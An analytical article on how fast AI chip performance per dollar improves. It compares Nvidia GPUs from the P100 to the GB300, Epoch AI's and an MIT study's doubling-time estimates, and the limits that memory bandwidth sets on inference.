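With FP16 on both chips, the gain is 53 ÷ 6 ≈ 8.9 times, and the doubling time rises from 1.5 to 2.0 years. An H100 price of $30,000 would make it 1.9 years. The P100's price is also uncertain. In 2016 the reseller Microway, in its *NVIDIA Tesla P100 Price Analysis*, quoted $7,374 for the version that TechPowerUp lists at $5,699. With that higher P100 price and an H100 at $34,000, the gain is 11.5 times and the doubling time is 1.8 years.

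### Why two chips cannot establish a trend

Even in one format, the answer depends a great deal on which two chips are compared. These are the results in FP16, at the prices in the first table:

| Chips | Years apart | Gain per dollar | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| P100 to A100 | 3.9 | 6.3 | 1.5 years |
| A100 to H100 | 2.4 | 1.6 | 3.6 years |
| H100 to GB200 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 2.0 years |
| H100 to GB300 | 2.7 | 1.8 | 3.3 years |
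| P100 to GB300 | 9.0 | 18 | 2.2 years |

The choice of chips can make progress appear to speed up, as with the A100, H100 and GB200, or slow down, as when the series starts from the P100 and uses the GB300 instead of the GB200.

Comparisons between chips released only a few years apart are very sensitive to errors in price. If a chip is exactly on the 2.5-year trend but its estimated price is wrong by 15%, comparing it with a chip released 2.7 years earlier could give a doubling time anywhere from 2.1 to 3.1 years. With a chip released nine years earlier, the range narrows to 2.4 to 2.6 years.

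Long comparisons have a different problem because they are more likely to include a one-time change, such as the introduction of tensor cores. The A100 reaches 78 teraFLOP/s in FP16 on its ordinary cores and 312 on its tensor cores, so tensor cores account for a factor of four in its 6.3-fold gain over the P100. Without that factor, the 18-fold gain from the P100 to the GB300 would be 4.4-fold, a doubling every 4.2 years. That rate understates progress, since tensor cores are a real improvement and Nvidia may find others.

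Individual GPUs also differ a lot from the trend. The width of the interval around Epoch's 2022 estimate implies that a typical GPU was above or below the fitted line by a factor of about three, assuming release dates were spread fairly evenly over the 15 years. Nvidia's flagships probably vary less than a list that mixes cheap gaming cards with workstation cards. Even so, the trend predicts that price-performance only about doubles between Hopper and Blackwell, and one chip that is unusually good or bad value can easily make that much difference.

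Fitting a line through all five chips, as Hobbhahn and Besiroglu did with their 470, uses more of the evidence. In FP16, the line gives a doubling time of 2.1 years, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 3.5. Leaving out the P100, so that every chip has tensor cores, raises the estimate to 3.0 years and makes the interval much wider. Doubling times of 2, 2.5 and 3 years are all well inside both intervals, so this test can't distinguish between them.

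## What Epoch's later estimates and an MIT study found

Several other estimates use more than five chips. Epoch AI's later estimates of the doubling time range from 1.7 to 2.6 years. Researchers at MIT's FutureTech group got 2.0 or 2.5 years for Nvidia's data-center GPUs, depending on the number format.

### Epoch's estimates from 2023 and 2024

In November 2023, Epoch AI estimated that FP32 price-performance had doubled every 2.1 years for 33 chips used in notable machine-learning experiments, with a 90% interval of 1.6 to 2.9 years. For GPUs in general, it estimated 2.5 years, as it had in 2022. The repeated 2.5-year figure adds little new evidence, because the list of general GPUs came from Sun and colleagues, whose data Epoch had also used in 2022.

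This time, Epoch AI adjusted release prices for inflation and, like Cotra, spread them over a fixed period of use (two years), which doesn't affect the growth rate. For chips that were only available to rent, such as Google's TPUs, it worked backwards from Google Cloud's July 2023 prices, assuming a 40% profit margin.

The 2.1-year doubling time is close to the 2.07 years that Hobbhahn and Besiroglu found for machine-learning GPUs in 2022. Both have the same weakness, because some of the growth may come from researchers choosing better chips.

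The next estimate, in Rahman's *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30% Each Year* (2024), was slower, equivalent to a doubling every 2.6 years. In their comparison with Epoch's work, Del Sozzo and colleagues list Epoch's estimate of growth in performance per dollar as 30% for both FP32 and FP16, and count 170 devices in its analyses.

### The 2026 estimate, weighted by spending

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, updated in November 2026, shows much faster progress. Performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023, doubling every 1.7 years. The 90% interval is 36% to 66% a year, or a doubling time of 1.4 to 2.3 years.

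Epoch AI calculates this from sales. For each quarter, it divides the total performance of all the AI chips sold by the total amount spent on them:

performance per dollar = sum of (TPP × units sold) ÷ sum of (price × units sold)

This average weights each chip by its share of total spending, so a chip that hardly anyone buys has almost no effect. The data cover 24 chips: seven each from Nvidia and AMD, six from Google, two from Huawei, and one each from Amazon and the Chinese company Cambricon. Epoch AI fitted an exponential trend to the 12 quarters from 2023 through 2025, with prices in constant 2025 dollars.

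Growth was about 6% a year until mid-2024, then sped up until performance per dollar was roughly doubling each year. The table shows why, using shares and averages calculated from Epoch's quarterly data. An average of 1 equals the performance per dollar of an H100 at its 2025 price.

| Quarter | Share of spending on H100 and H200 | Share on GB200 and GB300 | Average performance per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
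| Early 2023 | 48% | 0% | 0.92 |
| Late 2023 | 86% | 0% | 0.89 |
| Spring 2024 | 70% | 0% | 0.98 |
| Late 2024 | 51% | 20% | 1.29 |
| Spring 2025 | 14% | 60% | 1.96 |
| Late 2025 | 1% | 79% | 2.32 |

Until mid-2024, most spending went to one generation of chips, Hopper, so average price-performance could rise only through price cuts or sales of other products. Sales of the H20, a weaker Hopper chip that Nvidia made for the Chinese market, also held the average back. Blackwell then replaced Hopper within about a year.

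The 12 quarters therefore include only one full change of generation. Buyers bought mostly the same chips from one quarter to the next, so the quarters contain much less information than 12 separate measurements would. The 90% interval is probably too narrow.

The 2022 trend counted each GPU model once, at its release date, however many were sold. The 2026 estimate measures what the average dollar bought at the time of purchase. That average can stall while better chips are coming out, if buyers can't get them yet, and it can jump in a quarter with no new releases. The two measures can easily diverge over three years, though over decades they should grow at about the same rate unless buyers keep shifting towards chips that are better or worse value.

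### Google's and Amazon's chips

Epoch AI prices Google's and Amazon's chips at procurement cost, so both look like very good value. In late 2025, Google's TPU v6e scored 5.88 and Amazon's Trainium2 scored 4.38, compared with 2.33 for the GB300. Together, the two chips accounted for 5% of spending but 11% of the performance.

This raises the average but has little effect on the growth rate. Repeating the fit with only the five Nvidia product lines that Epoch AI lists separately gives 48% a year instead of 49%. The likely reason is that Google's chips were already a sizable part of the much smaller market of early 2023, so they raised the start of the series as well as the end.

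TPUs could distort later estimates more. Google and its partner Broadcom have begun selling them to outside customers, though those sales are not yet in the data. If Epoch AI uses the prices those customers pay, the average will fall even if the chips have not changed.

### Why Epoch gives both 1.7 and 2.5 years

Epoch AI's overview of AI chips, updated 13 days after the dashboard, still gives a doubling time of roughly 2.5 years with Blackwell included. At that rate, price-performance would improve 16-fold in ten years, compared with 59-fold if it doubled every 1.7 years.

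The periods covered explain part of the difference. The overview's figure goes back to the early 2010s, and a long-run average of 2.5 years can include a three-year stretch of faster growth. But Blackwell accounts for most of the growth since 2023, so if it continued the old pattern, the rest of the difference must come from how Epoch AI measures.

Most of it does. The next table repeats the 2026 fit with one or more choices changed.

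| Version of the 2026 estimate | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 49% | 1.7 years |
| Nominal dollars | 45% | 1.9 years |
| GB300 counted in FP8, not FP4 | 40% | 2.0 years |
| Nominal dollars and GB300 in FP8 | 36% | 2.2 years |
| Only the first and last quarters | 40% | 2.0 years |
| All three changes | 27% | 2.9 years |

The number format affects the doubling time most, because the GB300 accounted for more than half of all spending by late 2025 and a third of its TPP comes from FP4. If the GB300 is measured in FP8 and prices aren't adjusted for inflation, the doubling time is 2.2 years. An interval as wide as Epoch's would include 2.5 years.

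The last two rows show how much the shape of the curve affects the estimated growth rate. Performance per dollar rose about 2.5-fold between the first quarter and the last, or 40% a year. The fitted line is steeper because the data are flat at first and then climb quickly. Fitting all 12 quarters is at least as good a method as comparing two, but a trend that depends this much on the method is a weak basis for a long forecast.

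So the two figures are compatible, but they measure different things. The 1.7-year figure describes what AI companies got for their money between 2023 and 2025, including the benefit of FP4 and the effect of inflation. It isn't good evidence that the underlying rate of progress has risen.

### The MIT study

Del Sozzo and colleagues studied 102 Nvidia data-center GPUs released from 2007 to 2025, whereas Epoch AI had used large mixed samples before 2026. They used release prices, not adjusted for inflation, and dense speeds. For each number format, they switched from ordinary cores to tensor cores as soon as a chip had tensor cores that supported it.

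For the 68 GPUs with usable prices, FP16 performance per dollar grew 40.8% a year, doubling every 2.0 years. FP32 performance per dollar grew 31.3% a year, doubling every 2.5 years. Counting sparse speeds raised these rates to 49.7% and 39.6%. When only the fastest GPU of each year was counted, annual growth was 2 to 3 percentage points lower than for the whole group, mainly because prices rose faster for the fastest GPUs.

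The FP32 result is close to the 2022 estimate of 32.5% a year, but the match is partly luck, because the two studies used different chips and different kinds of arithmetic. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu left out tensor cores, while Del Sozzo and colleagues included them and treated TF32, the 19-bit format, as FP32. On an H100, that choice alone multiplies the speed by about seven. On ordinary cores, FP32 performance per dollar has barely moved since 2016, as the comparison of the P100 with the GB300 showed.

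Most of the gap between 40.8% for FP16 and 31.3% for FP32 comes from the one-time halving of the bits and from tensor cores supporting FP16 three years before they supported TF32. Nvidia's GPUs had no hardware support for FP16 before 2016, so Del Sozzo and colleagues used FP32 speeds for the older ones. The two series therefore start out identical, and by the 2020s the FP16 speeds are about twice as high.

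The prices aren't fully independent of Epoch's either, since Epoch's database was one of the sources.

#### The criticism of Epoch's method

Del Sozzo and colleagues criticize Epoch's 2023 and 2024 studies for sampling many kinds of device, which gives too much weight to ones that few AI developers use. They also criticize Epoch for analyzing the speeds of tensor cores separately from those of ordinary cores. Both kinds share the space on a chip, so a designer can give up some of one to get more of the other, and tracking only one kind misses the effect of that choice.

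Both criticisms apply more strongly to the 2022 report, though it was not their target, because it includes many gaming cards and excludes tensor cores.

The choice of chips makes a big difference to speed but a much smaller one to speed per dollar:

| Growth per year | Del Sozzo and colleagues | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| FP16 speed | 62% | 36% |
| FP32 speed | 51% | 28% |
| FP16 speed per dollar | 41% | 30% |
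| FP32 speed per dollar | 31% | 30% |

The performance of data-center GPUs grew faster than that of the devices in Epoch's sample, but their release prices also rose by 14.8% a year, which offsets most of the advantage.

Epoch AI said in 2022 that it wanted an estimate based on more or better data that would hold up under reasonable changes to the analysis. A broad sample serves that aim. With hundreds of GPUs, one odd price hardly matters, and including every kind of card makes the result depend less on which cards researchers prefer at the time. Keeping tensor cores separate also helps with forecasting, because it prevents a one-time jump from looking like steady growth. Epoch AI acknowledges the jump, describing tensor cores and AI number formats as additional improvements on top of its 36% trend in 16-bit speed.

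For anyone buying AI chips, though, the criticism is right. A rougher estimate for the chips that developers buy is more useful than a precise one for gaming cards, and those developers do use tensor cores. The MIT study only partly solves the problem of seldom-used devices, because it also counts every model once, including many minor variants. Epoch's 2026 estimate solves it more directly by weighting each chip by spending.

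Another study shows how strongly the estimate depends on the sample. According to Del Sozzo and colleagues, Martin Baily and colleagues found that the price of a unit of GPU speed fell by about 24% a year. At that rate, performance per dollar doubles every 2.5 years, as in Epoch's 2022 report. Like Epoch's report, the study by Baily and colleagues used many classes of GPU, measured FP32 and left out tensor cores.

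Del Sozzo and colleagues doubt that the rates they found will last, because many of the gains came from short-term measures such as using number formats with fewer bits and joining several pieces of silicon into one GPU.

### What peak arithmetic leaves out

All of these estimates use the peak speeds on specification sheets, but real workloads run slower. Epoch AI cites 20% to 70% of the peak for training AI models. The bottleneck is often memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can move data in from its memory.

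To produce one token of text for one user, an H100 running a model with 50 billion 8-bit weights has to read all 50 gigabytes of them, which takes about 15 milliseconds at 3.3 terabytes per second. The arithmetic, about 100 billion operations, takes 0.05 milliseconds at the peak FP8 speed, so the chip would spend more than 99% of its time waiting for data. Operators get around this by serving many users at once, so that each reading of the weights produces many tokens, but each user's data also takes up memory and bandwidth.

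Memory bandwidth per dollar has improved very slowly, growing 7.8% a year in Del Sozzo and colleagues' data, which means it doubles about every nine years. Memory capacity per dollar grew 9.0% a year. At those rates, a dollar would buy about 31 times as much FP16 speed after ten years but only about twice as much bandwidth. For work limited by memory, even a doubling time of 2.5 years is far too optimistic.

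Blackwell did better than this trend, with bandwidth rising roughly as much as arithmetic speed. The highest bandwidth in the MIT data is 7.7 terabytes per second, for a Blackwell chip, about 2.3 times the H100's. FP8 speed rose by about the same factor from the H100 to the B200.

*Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index, which rates chips for inference, the running of finished models. The index accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as FLOP/s, and gives its ratings in GB300 equivalents.

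In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li applied the index to chip sales and found that capacity for agentic inference, in which a model carries out a task over many steps, had grown 4.6-fold in a year. Total 8-bit computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold.

Both figures measure total capacity, which grows when companies buy more chips, even if price-performance stays the same. If both totals cover the same chips, they also have the same cost, so agentic inference capacity per dollar grew by a factor about 1.8 times as large as 8-bit speed per dollar did (4.6 ÷ 2.6 ≈ 1.8). FP8 price-performance would then have understated recent progress in agentic inference, whereas the long-run bandwidth trend suggests that peak speeds overstate it.

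An inference score also depends on how many requests the chips handle at once. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) gives benchmark results for Vera Rubin, Nvidia's successor to Blackwell. With 1,536 simultaneous requests, the system produced about 48,900 tokens per second, or 32 for each user. With five requests, it produced about 800 per second in total, but each user got 161. A company that needs fast responses therefore gets far fewer tokens for its money than one that can accept slower ones on the same hardware.
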